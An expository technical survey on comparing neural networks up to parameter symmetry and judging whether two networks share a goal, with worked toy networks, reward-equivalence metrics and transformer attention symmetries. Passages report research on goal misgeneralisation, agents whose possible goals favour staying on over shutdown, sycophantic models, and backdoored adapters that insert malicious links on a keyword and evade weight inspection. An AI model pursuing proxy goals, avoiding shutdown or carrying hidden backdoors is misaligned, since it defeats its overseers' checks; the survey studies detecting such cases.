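# Deciding when two neural networks represent the same values up to symmetry

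## The problem and a small example

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable settings, called weights. Training changes the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Two networks with different weights can compute exactly the same function, or they can agree on every training example but give different outputs on new inputs. To tell these cases apart, some methods line up the weights of the two networks, some compare the internal activity that the same inputs produce in both, and some join half of one network to half of the other and check whether the hybrid still works. All of these methods have to ignore differences in form that don't change what a network computes, which is what mathematicians mean by "up to symmetry".

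For AI safety, the question matters most when training has produced something like a goal. A developer who compresses a system or trains it further would like to know whether the new version still pursues the same goal. Behavioural tests can show this only for the situations tested. Examining the internals could in principle show more, but only if the developer knows which internal differences matter.

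### Layers, weights and representations

Most networks consist of layers of units, or neurons. A unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(x) = max(0, x). The result is the unit's activation. Units between the input and the output are called hidden units, and a hidden unit's readout is the weight that multiplies its activation when the network computes the output.

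A layer's representation of an input is the vector of activations the layer produces for it. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) stacks these vectors into a matrix with one row per input and one column per unit. To compare two networks, a researcher records one such matrix from each network using the same inputs, called probe inputs.

Swapping two hidden units, along with their incoming weights and readouts, doesn't change what the network computes, so their order is arbitrary. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) uses this permutation of neurons as its opening example of a symmetry. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings, so comparing unit 7 in one network with unit 7 in another is of little use unless someone has matched the units first.

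Zhao and colleagues distinguish symmetries that leave the output unchanged for all inputs from weaker ones that preserve it only on particular data. From here on, "parameter symmetry" means the strict kind, a change to a network's weights that leaves its output the same on every possible input. A symmetry orbit is the set of all weight settings that such changes connect. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) defines the orbit to include networks with different numbers of hidden units, which conveniently puts a network with a superfluous unit in the same orbit as the network without it.

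A network's representations are only loosely tied to its behaviour. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to classify handwritten digits. They then altered its weights so that the hidden activations for 1,024 training images together resembled a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted label of any image in the training set.

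### Goals that fit the training data equally well

The inputs a network receives in use often differ from those in its training data, a difference called distribution shift. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a network under distribution shift competently pursues an unintended goal that fitted training as well as the intended one. In the standard example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), an agent learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and went to the end.

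*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the reward was specified correctly, since the agent received it if and only if it collected the coin. But "collect the coin" and "go to the end of the level" required the same moves throughout training, so the reward could not distinguish between the two goals. Langosco and colleagues separate this from a failure of capability, where the agent would die or get stuck in an unfamiliar level. They regard the failure of goals as potentially more dangerous, because an agent that keeps its skills can use them to reach arbitrarily bad states.

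Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call the unintended goal a proxy. They define a level of a game as non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, and as distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy is not optimal for the true goal. They focus on training in which distinguishing levels are rare. Similarly, a single input is distinguishing if two goals that agree throughout training require different outputs or actions on it. If training contains no such input, a perfect training record is no evidence about which of the two goals the network has learned. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that which goal an agent learns depends on its whole training history, including the early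 stages.

### Four kinds of sameness

"The same" can mean at least four things for a pair of networks. From strict to loose:

- Same weights up to symmetry: a series of known symmetries, such as reordering units, turns one network into the other.
- Same function: the two networks give equal outputs on every possible input, whatever their weights look like.
- Same goal: the two networks favour the same outcomes in every situation, though the numbers they output may differ.
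- Same behaviour on training inputs: the two networks act alike on the data they were fitted to, and nothing follows about the rest.

The top two would be the same if "symmetry" covered every function-preserving change, known or unknown. In practice, researchers work from a list of symmetries that may be incomplete. Mathematicians have proved that the usual list is complete for some kinds of network. ReLU networks are harder. Zhao and colleagues describe hidden symmetries in them that reordering and rescaling units do not account for, and Theiss and colleagues give a longer list but say they do not claim it is complete. So failing to find a symmetry between two networks does not prove that their functions differ.

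Two networks can have the same goal without computing the same function. For example, if one network gives every option double the score that the other does, both rank the options in the same order. Which changes to the scores preserve a goal is a question about the equivalence of reward functions, and the answer is less obvious than this example suggests.

Goal misgeneralisation is possible because networks that behave the same way in training can have different goals. Networks with the same goal can also behave differently if they are not equally competent. Even very small networks trained under ordinary conditions can match on every training input while computing different functions. Theiss and colleagues trained networks with two hidden ReLU units on exclusive-or, a logical function with four input combinations, and obtained six distinct solutions. These fell into two families, which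 solve the same task with different functions. Klabunde and colleagues warn that larger models may agree closely on a given set of inputs only because those inputs are easy, and that inputs from outside the training distribution tend to amplify differences.

Equal accuracy is an even weaker condition than equal behaviour. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026), pairs of networks with different training histories reached average accuracies of 98.6% and 98.5% but disagreed on 2.7% of predictions.

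A comparison method can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a verdict that two networks differ when one is only a harmless re-encoding of the other, meaning that its internal form is different but it behaves the same on all inputs, including those unlike the training data. A miss is a verdict that two networks are the same when they behave differently under distribution shift. Someone checking a system before release would probably fear a miss more, since it lets a changed goal through. False alarms also matter, because every retrained network differs internally from its predecessor, and a method that flags every one gives the checker no information.

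### Networks A, B, C and D

Both errors appear in four networks small enough to work through by hand. Suppose a game agent scores each possible move and takes the one with the highest score. The scoring network has two inputs for each move: c, how much nearer the move brings the agent to the coin, and e, how much nearer it brings the agent to the end of the level. In training, the coin is always at the end of the level, so c = e, and both take the values 0, 1 and 2.

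*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) counts a policy as planning towards an internally represented goal if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. One of the paper's examples is PlaNet, an agent with a learned reward model, a separate component that scores predicted futures so that the agent can choose among them. The four networks serve as that component, so it makes sense to speak of a goal even though each has only two hidden units. A goal would be much harder to locate in a policy that consists of one undivided network, and the paper treats the extent to which such policies have goals of this kind as an open question.

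| Network | Hidden units, in order | Output |
|---|---|---|
| A | ReLU(c), ReLU(c − 1) | first + second |
| B | ReLU(c − 1), ReLU(2c) | first + ½ · second |
| C | ReLU(e), ReLU(e − 1) | first + second |
| D | ReLU(c), ReLU(c − 1), 10 · ReLU(1 − c) | first + second + 0 · third |

Network A has the intended goal. Its score depends on the coin alone.

B computes the same function as A, but its two units have swapped places and one has been rescaled. The unit that was ReLU(c) now has twice the incoming weight and half the readout weight. These changes cancel because ReLU(2c) = 2 · ReLU(c) for every value of c.

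C has A's structure with e in place of c. Its score depends on the end of the level alone.

D is A with a third hidden unit, which is active whenever c is below 1. This unit's readout is zero, so its activation never affects the output.

The next table shows the hidden activations and outputs on the three training inputs and on a fourth input, c = 2, e = 0. This fourth input represents a move that leads straight to the coin but no closer to the end of the level.

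| Network | Hidden, c = e = 0 | Hidden, c = e = 1 | Hidden, c = e = 2 | Training outputs | Hidden, c = 2, e = 0 | Output, c = 2, e = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | 0, 1, 3 | (2, 1) | 3 |
| B | (0, 0) | (0, 2) | (1, 4) | 0, 1, 3 | (1, 4) | 3 |
| C | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | 0, 1, 3 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| D | (0, 0, 10) | (1, 0, 0) | (2, 1, 0) | 0, 1, 3 | (2, 1, 0) | 3 |

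All four networks output 0, 1 and 3 in training. On the distinguishing input, A, B and D output 3 and C outputs 0. A choice between two moves shows that this is a difference in goals, not competence. Suppose one move has c = 2 and e = 0, and the other has c = 0 and e = 2. Network A scores them 3 and 0, while network C scores them 0 and 3, so the two agents choose opposite moves by the same margin.

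B and D are re-encodings of A that lie in its symmetry orbit, and they are harmless as long as the weights stay fixed. When Braun and colleagues added random noise to the weights of digit classifiers, those with rescaled units or with extra units of zero readout lost accuracy faster than the originals. D is also a somewhat extreme example, because training that penalises large weights would shrink a unit that contributes nothing, and so would be unlikely to produce a useless unit with an activation of 10. The unit nevertheless changes the representation a great deal. In A, the hidden vector for input 1 is closer to the vector for input 0 (distance 1) than to the vector for input 2 (distance about 1.4). In D, the distance between inputs 0 and 1 grows to about 10, while the distance between inputs 1 and 2 stays at about 1.4. Someone comparing these distances would conclude that D groups its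 inputs quite differently from A.

C has a changed goal that training cannot reveal. Each hidden unit of A has weight 1 on c and 0 on e, and each hidden unit of C has weight 0 on c and 1 on e. Moving from A to C therefore adds e − c to what every hidden unit receives, and e − c is zero on every training input. Braun and colleagues describe the general operation, which adds to a network's first-layer weights any change that acts only along input directions absent from the training data. They list it with reordering, rescaling and useless units as a way to alter a network while preserving its function. It does preserve the function for inputs confined to the training directions, but not for inputs outside them, as their own experiment on digit classifiers shows. Of the transformations they tested, only this one made the networks more sensitive to input noise, because noise pushes inputs in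 directions that training never covered.

A good method has to return "same" for A and B, "same" for A and D, and "different" for A and C. Always answering "same" gets B and D right, and always answering "different" gets C right, but getting all three right is harder. C's hidden activations equal A's on every training input, while B's and D's do not, so comparing these activations directly gives the wrong answer for all three pairs. To distinguish C from A, a method has to use either the weights on c and e or inputs on which c and e differ.

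## When two goals count as the same goal

Doubling all of a network's scores doesn't change its goal. Other changes also preserve the goal but are harder to recognise, and some preserve it in one environment but not in another. The most precise account of which changes preserve a goal comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards.

### Changes that leave a goal intact

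A reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each transition, in which an agent in state s takes action a and arrives in state s′. The environment's dynamics specify the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its return is the sum of the rewards it collects, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. An optimal policy has the highest expected return.

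Two reward functions might count as the same goal if they have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, if they rank all policies in the same order. The difference matters when the best option is unavailable. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes a case with three states, X, Y and Z. The user prefers X to Y and Y to Z, but the agent has learned to prefer X to Z and Z to Y. Under either ranking, the agent goes to X. If X becomes unreachable, the agent goes to Z, the user's least favourite.

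Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number, so the ranking doesn't change. Adding a constant c to every reward also preserves the ranking if the agent collects rewards forever, because every return then rises by c/(1 − γ). In a game that can end early, adding a constant may change the goal, because an extra point for every step gives the agent a reason to delay reaching the coin.

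Potential shaping is less obvious. Engineers often add rewards for partial progress, because an agent learns slowly when the only reward comes at the end. To do this safely, they choose a function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and replace R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent gains by entering a state of high potential and pays on leaving it. Over three steps, the added terms come to

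[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum telescopes to γ^TΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) after T steps. If Φ is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, and the optimal policies stay optimal. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that no other added term guarantees this. For any term that is not potential shaping, there is some reward and some dynamics for which none of the original optimal policies remains optimal.

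If the dynamics are fixed, though, the reward can change in more ways without changing the goal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) defines one such change, called S′-redistribution. When an action can lead to several next states, one can raise the reward for some and lower it for others, as long as the average, weighted by each state's probability, stays the same. The rewards for impossible transitions can take any value.

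A two-step game illustrates these changes. From the start, the agent can either walk to a path or jump, which lands it on a coin or in a pit with equal probability. The second step takes it to an end state. The original reward is 1 for reaching the path, 4 for the coin, and 0 for the pit and for the second step. The discount factor γ is 0.9. In the shaped version, Φ is 3 at the start, 10 on the path, and 0 everywhere else.

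| Reward function | Start to path | Path to end | Jump to coin | Jump to pit | Return of walking | Expected return of jumping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Doubled | 2 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Shaped | 7 | −10 | 1 | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| Redistributed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Jumping has a higher return than walking in every row. With shaping, the first step of walking earns 7, more than either outcome of a jump, but the second step earns −10, so the return from walking is 7 − 0.9 × 10 = −2. Shaping lowers both returns by 3, the potential of the starting state. The redistributed version rewards the pit instead of the coin, but no policy's expected return changes, because a jumping agent cannot choose where it lands.

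### Measuring the distance between two rewards

In practice, two reward functions rarely match exactly even after the harmless changes are undone, so researchers have looked for ways to measure how far apart they are. Three proposals each convert both rewards to a standard form (canonicalise), remove differences of scale (normalise) and compare the results (measure).

The Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC, of Gleave and colleagues uses the standard form

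C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

Here E is an average over states S and S′ and actions A, drawn independently from distributions the user chooses. Raising Φ(s) lowers R(s, a, s′) and the average reward for leaving s by the same amount, so Φ(s) cancels when the formula subtracts that average from R(s, a, s′). The added terms cancel Φ(s′) in the same way, which removes the shaping. EPIC then computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a sample of transitions, which is unaffected by scale and constant shifts. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

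Because EPIC draws S and S′ independently, it evaluates rewards on transitions that cannot happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. Such transitions never appear in the data used to learn a reward function, so its output on them is likely to be arbitrary. The paper's Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) keeps the structure of EPIC's formula but draws next states from a model of the environment. Like EPIC, it is unaffected by shaping, positive scaling and constant shifts.

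In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) argue that EPIC and DARD remove too little because they leave redistribution in place. In a fixed environment, two reward functions rank all policies alike if and only if scaling, shaping and redistribution turn one into the other. In the two-step game, for example, if DARD's formula averages over both actions equally, it gives 2.5 for the coin and −1.5 for the pit under the original reward, and the reverse under the redistributed one. DARD therefore gives a nonzero distance between two rewards that rank every policy identically.

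STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances whose standard form removes redistribution too. One version is

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where V(s) is the expected return from state s under some fixed policy, and the average is over the next states S′ that the dynamics allow. Averaging removes redistribution, and the V terms remove shaping. Suppose the fixed policy in the two-step game chooses between walking and jumping at random. Under the original reward, V(start) is 1.5, so walking gets 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and jumping gets 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. Under the shaped reward, V(start) is −1.5 and V(path) is −10, so walking gets 7 + 1.5 − 9 = −0.5 and jumping gets −1 + 1.5 = 0.5. The redistributed reward gives the same pair, and the doubled one gives −1 and 1. To normalise, divide each pair by its largest absolute value. All four versions become −1 and 1,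 and the distance between any two of them is zero.

Another argument for STARC concerns regret. This is the return an agent loses, measured by one reward, when it follows a policy that the other reward ranks higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case regret, measured as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst achievable returns. EPIC's guarantee depends instead on the size of the rewards, which shaping can inflate without widening that gap. In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the comparable version of STARC.

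Estimating a STARC distance from samples is harder. For a simulated robot arm, the true distance between a reward and its shaped copy is zero, but the estimate was about 0.90. The estimated distance was 1.26 for a reward with an added second target and 1.71 for the original reward with its sign reversed. The estimates rank the three rewards correctly, but someone who took any large estimate as evidence of a changed goal would wrongly flag the shaped copy.

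### When the environment changes

Suppose someone alters the two-step game so that a jump always ends in the pit. Under the original reward, walking now returns 1 and jumping returns 0, so the agent should walk. The doubled and shaped rewards also favour walking, by 2 to 0 and −2 to −3 respectively. Under the redistributed reward, jumping returns 4, and the best policy is to jump every time.

Skalse and colleagues prove that redistributing a reward in a way that is harmless under the training dynamics can have almost any effect under new dynamics. For any original reward and any choice of training and new dynamics, you can choose an expected reward for every state and action where the two dynamics differ, and some such redistribution will produce exactly those expected rewards under the new dynamics. A learning method that cannot tell redistributed rewards apart therefore guarantees nothing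 once enough of the dynamics have changed. The proof requires rewards that depend on the next state, because rewards that depend only on the current state and action leave nothing to redistribute.

Whether EPIC removes too little depends on what the comparison is for. In a fixed environment, its sensitivity to redistribution causes false alarms. When the dynamics may change, that sensitivity is valuable, and a STARC distance computed with the training dynamics would miss a real difference. It would put networks A and C at distance zero too, because training never reaches a state where the coin and the end of the level are apart. The *STARC* paper recommends using the dynamics of the environment where the reward will be used. That is sensible if anyone knows them, but a safety check often concerns situations nobody has foreseen. EPIC doesn't need to know the new dynamics, but it relies on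 a learned reward's output for impossible transitions, such as a robot teleporting.

### Goals without a reward function

Computing any of these distances requires a reward function. Networks A to D can supply something close to one because they are scoring components. A trained policy only outputs actions, and a language model only outputs probabilities for the next piece of text. Neither has to contain a part that returns a reward for a given transition.

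Skalse and colleagues show that behaviour only partly determines the reward. Even unlimited observation of an optimal policy cannot distinguish between rewards that make the same actions optimal. An imperfect agent can reveal more. If it makes worse mistakes less often, in a known, regular way, we can infer from the frequency of each mistake how much worse it is than the best action. Only shaping and redistribution then remain undetermined, but they leave enough ambiguity for the pit problem to arise.

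*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) uses the term "training-compatible goal set" for the goals that evidence from training alone can't rule out. The set contains every reward function under which the trained agent's action has the highest expected reward in each state visited during training. For the coin game, it includes both rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end of the level.

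The set of training-compatible goals is large because the rewards of many unvisited states can vary freely. Krakovna and Kramar use this freedom to study an agent that can choose to shut down in a new situation. If a training-compatible goal favours shutdown, swapping the reward of the shutdown state with that of a state the agent could visit repeatedly gives another training-compatible goal that favours staying on. If there are n suitable states to swap with, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favour staying on. The proof assumes that no training state is reachable from the new situation, that rewards are never negative and that the agent gives enough weight to the future.

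To turn this into a prediction about a trained agent, they also assume that training picks a goal from the set at random. This assumption is doubtful because Brown and Young found that the goal an agent learns depends on its training history. The size of the set also overstates how much its goals differ, since it includes scaled copies of the same goal. Still, some of the goals do differ, and we cannot tell from the training record which of them the agent learned.

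### Can anyone read a goal from the weights?

The weights should help. Atkinson (2024) points out in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* that a network's weights and architecture together determine its behaviour on all possible inputs. For a policy, that includes its choices in states it never reached during training.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can extract a goal this way. They appeal to multiple realisability, the idea from philosophy that very different physical or computational states can play the same role. Two systems may seek cheese by entirely different mechanisms, and even one system may contain several. There is then no reason to expect a classifier trained to recognise cheese-seeking from the internals of some systems to work on others.

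To support the argument, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 linear feed-forward networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks. They then used a second classifier, called a probe, to predict from the raw weights which task each network had learned. Linear and non-linear probes both performed at chance. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the type of probe might explain this result, but they think the deeper reason is that the weights do not directly encode goals.

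Their description mentions no step to help the probes account for symmetry, such as putting hidden units in a standard order. The lack of such a step could by itself explain the result. Suppose a network has one input x, one hidden unit with incoming weight w, and a readout v, so that its output is v·w·x. One task needs a slope of 6 and the other a slope of −6. The pairs (w, v) = (2, 3) and (−2, −3) both solve the first task, while (2, −3) and (−2, 3) solve the second. If training is equally likely to find either solution to a task, each weight is positive half the time whichever task the network has learned. No weighted sum of w and v can separate the tasks, because they form the exclusive-or pattern, but the product v·w separates them perfectly.

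A non-linear probe could learn to multiply the weights in this tiny case. But with ten hidden units, each solution has millions of orderings, each with 1,024 versions that differ in sign, so 1,000 examples are very few. The obvious control would be to give the probe the product of the weight matrices, which is the same for all these versions. Without this control, the experiment cannot show that the goals were absent from the weights. This explanation applies only if the networks have a hidden layer, and "linear feed-forward" could also describe networks without one.

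The philosophical argument is stronger than the experiment. Two networks can favour the same outcomes while computing different functions, so symmetry accounts for only some of the ways to realise a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that a goal may lie partly outside the agent. A mouse that searches only for something yellow is seeking cheese as long as the yellow things around it are cheese, but no one could tell from the mouse's internals alone that cheese was its goal.

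Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model, could tell what small networks do from weights printed as text. In November 2026, several follow-up studies tested whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and other models could do the same, and some included re-encoded networks.

The cleanest test of re-encoding used a different model, deepseek-v4.1-flash. *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (Crayton, 2026) tested it on networks of 1,218 weights that play repeated two-player games. Crayton obfuscated some of the networks by reordering, rescaling and padding their hidden units, much as B and D alter A. One task was to state a network's action after each of fifteen histories of the opponent's play. The model got all fifteen actions right in all 21 attempts on the plain networks and in 13 of 15 attempts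 on the obfuscated ones. In both failures, it gave the correct actions shifted by one position.

In the other reading task, the model had to recover the network's whole strategy as a small program, and Crayton checked each program on every sequence of opponent moves up to length ten. The model succeeded in 62 of 66 attempts. On the strategies common to all conditions, it scored 16 of 18 with plain weights and 18 of 18 with obfuscated ones. It did much worse at repairing a network with one altered output, succeeding in 4 of 18 attempts. Still, the reading results count against the view that multiple realisability makes it impossible to work out a network's behaviour from its weights, at least in very small networks.

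Results for Claude are more mixed. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) showed Claude the weights of four networks that play Atari games from the console's memory. Claude named the game in 14 of 20 attempts, and in 6 of 8 when Kundu had reordered the hidden units. It always recognised Pong and Freeway but never Ms. Pac-Man. The reordering was an easy test because Claude relied mainly on which inputs had unusually large weights and which actions the output layer favoured, and neither depends on the order of the hidden units. Claude also recalled published maps of what each byte of the console's memory stores.

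For simpler control tasks, Kundu padded the networks so that their shape would not reveal the task. Claude correctly identified the task in 7 of 20 attempts with one padding and 6 of 20 with another. On reordered copies, it was right in 2 of 8 and 1 of 8 attempts. It usually guessed whichever well-known task had the same number of inputs and outputs.

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found the same habit with image classifiers of about 125,000 weights. Claude correctly worked out that one classifier's outputs fell into two groups, vehicles and animals. When Ahmed changed the order of the outputs, Claude found the groups in their new positions but named the classes from the dataset's usual order, and all nine of its interpretations of class pairs were wrong. It also mistook a satellite-image classifier with 99.57% accuracy for a classifier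 of animal photographs, and labelled the output for trees "frog". Most of these results come from single runs, but they suggest that Claude can find real structure in weights and still misinterpret it, which matters a great deal when the aim is to read a network's goal from its weights.

Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view of Astra in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. Astra and Claude each named the game in 12 of 12 attempts on the MIT study's networks, and both fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights, which destroys the function. On networks trained for three new games, Astra recovered where objects appear on the board but mostly missed the rules. For a version of Whac-A-Mole, it described the agent as collecting moles by stepping on them, but the agent had to stand there and hit them.

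Two of the studies come closer to comparing goals. Kundu trained three pairs of small language models. One model in each pair answered honestly, and the other agreed with whatever the user suggested. Claude identified the sycophantic model from the weights in all six attempts, two for each pair. The sycophantic models had learned to copy the user's answer label, which probably made the difference easier to find than most differences in goals.

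Two models are harder to compare when they differ only on particular inputs. Goworek and colleagues tested this with pairs of adapters, small sets of extra weights that modify a language model. One adapter in each pair was harmless, and the other had a backdoor that made the model insert malicious links or refuse to help when a keyword appeared. Working only from the weights, Astra chose the right adapter in 13 of 32 attempts at one reasoning setting and 17 of 32 at a higher one, no better than guessing. It did not find the keyword or describe what the backdoor did in any of the 64 attempts.

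## Changes to weights that leave a network's function unchanged

To read a goal from a network's weights, you have to know which features of the weights could have been different without affecting what the network does. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) states that if a parameter symmetry changes any quantity computed from a network's internals, that quantity is a property of one particular choice of weights and not of the function. In networks A and B, the order of the hidden units and the size of their activations are such quantities. The symmetries, and therefore the quantities they leave unchanged, depend on the network's architecture.

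### Networks with one hidden layer

Suppose a network has one hidden layer, and unit j has incoming weights w_j, bias b_j and readout a_j. The output is

f(x) = Σ a_j σ(w_j · x + b_j),

where the sum runs over the hidden units and σ is the activation function, such as ReLU or the S-shaped function tanh. Theiss and colleagues catalogue the symmetries of these networks. The simpler ones are as follows.

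| Symmetry | Change | Why the output stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Put the units in a different order, each with its own w, b and a | A sum does not depend on the order of its terms |
| Positive scaling (ReLU) | (w, b, a) → (αw, αb, a/α) for any α > 0 | ReLU(αz) = α · ReLU(z) |
| Sign flip (tanh) | (w, b, a) → (−w, −b, −a) | tanh(−z) = −tanh(z) |
| Duplicated units | Replace a unit with several that share its w and b and whose readouts add up to a | The copies have equal activations, so only the sum of their readouts matters |
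| Cancelling units | Add units that share the same w and b and whose readouts add up to 0 | The shared activation ends up multiplied by 0 |
| Constant units | Add units with w = 0 whose contributions a · σ(b) add up to 0 | Each contributes a fixed number, whatever the input |

Applying a permutation and a scaling with α = 2 to network A gives network B. The third unit of D has a readout of zero, which makes it the smallest possible set of cancelling units.

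Scaling requires a positive α because ReLU treats positive and negative numbers differently. Reversing the sign of a ReLU unit's input has a more complicated effect. For every z, ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, so the reversal changes the output by a multiple of z, which is a linear function of the input. If the changes from several reversed units add up to zero, the network's function survives. Theiss and colleagues give the example of a tent-shaped function,

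ReLU(x + 1) − 2 · ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1),

which rises from 0 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 0 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Reversing all three units gives

ReLU(−x − 1) − 2 · ReLU(−x) + ReLU(−x + 1).

The two networks differ by (x + 1) − 2x + (x − 1) = 0, so they compute the same function. No permutation or positive scaling connects them, because all the incoming weights are positive in one network and negative in the other. Reversing only one of the units would change the function.

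GELU and SiLU, two smoother activation functions common in language models, satisfy the same identity as ReLU, so the tent construction works for them too. However, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) say in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* that a layer of GELU units has only permutation symmetries.

Among networks with two hidden units, the symmetry orbit of network A contains both orders of A's units, with each unit scaled by any positive factor. With three hidden units, the extra unit can respond to anything as long as its readout is zero, as in D, so the orbit grows with the width of the network.

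### Transformers

Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector for each token, which is a word or part of a word, and each layer adds an update to that vector. The running total is called the residual stream. The updates come from feed-forward layers, which in the standard design are networks with one hidden layer like those above, and attention layers, which move information between tokens.

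An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head has four weight matrices. The query matrix W_Q and the key matrix W_K determine how strongly one token draws on another. For tokens with vectors x_m and x_n, written as rows, the score is, up to a fixed constant,

x_m W_Q W_Kᵀ x_nᵀ.

The head converts the scores into proportions that add up to 1, uses them to average the tokens' vectors, and multiplies the result by the value matrix W_V and the output matrix W_O. The query and key matrices only ever appear as the product W_Q W_Kᵀ, and the other two only as W_V W_O. For any invertible matrices M and N, the changes

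W_Q → W_Q M, W_K → W_K (M⁻¹)ᵀ

W_V → W_V N, W_O → N⁻¹ W_O

leave both products as they were, because M cancels M⁻¹ and N cancels N⁻¹. The order of the heads is also arbitrary, since the layer adds their outputs together.

This is far more freedom than permutation alone provides. In a head with 64 dimensions, M has 4,096 entries, and almost any choice of them works. *Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment* (Maurya, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows the error that can result from ignoring this freedom. If two copies of a head differ only in that one has W_Q multiplied by c and W_K divided by c, they compute the same scores. But averaging their query matrices and, separately, their key matrices gives scores that are (1 + c)(1 + 1/c)/4 times the correct ones, or about 2.8 times for c = 9. A comparison should therefore use the product of the query and key matrices,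 which is the same in both copies.

*Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) proves that plain attention layers have no symmetries beyond head permutations and these invertible changes, under conditions that nearly all weights meet. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) states the conditions as requiring that the matrices have full rank and that no two heads in a layer have the same query-key product. The second condition rules out an attention version of duplicated units described by Theus and colleagues, in which a head is split into two copies with the same scores, one carrying a fraction α of the output and the other 1 − α.

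Many current models have less freedom than this because they use rotary position encoding, which makes the score depend on how far apart two tokens are. The method groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs. It rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. The score becomes

x_m W_Q R W_Kᵀ x_nᵀ,

where the rotation R depends on the distance m − n. R now stands between M and M⁻¹, so they cancel only if M commutes with R, meaning that the order in which one applies them makes no difference.

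Let one pair of query coordinates be (q₁, q₂) and the matching pair of key coordinates be (k₁, k₂). Without rotation, the score is q₁k₁ + q₂k₂, and doubling q₁ while halving k₁ preserves it. If the tokens are far enough apart for a quarter turn, the score is q₂k₁ − q₁k₂, and the same change turns it into ½q₂k₁ − 2q₁k₂. Doubling both query coordinates and halving both key coordinates preserves the score at every distance, as does rotating the query and the key by the same angle.

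Tran and colleagues prove that, again for nearly all weights, M can only rotate each pair and rescale it as a whole, which reduces the 4,096 free numbers in a 64-dimensional head to 64. All the value-output changes remain possible, because the positional rotation does not apply to those matrices. Older models that add a position vector to each token's input also keep the full query-key symmetry, since the addition only changes the layer's input.

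Grouped-query attention also restricts the symmetries. Several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix, so they must all undergo the same value-output change. *GaugeQuant (2026)* searches among equivalent weights for ones that are easier to compress. It rotates the value and output matrices but not the query and key matrices, because rotary encoding leaves too few query-key rotations to help.

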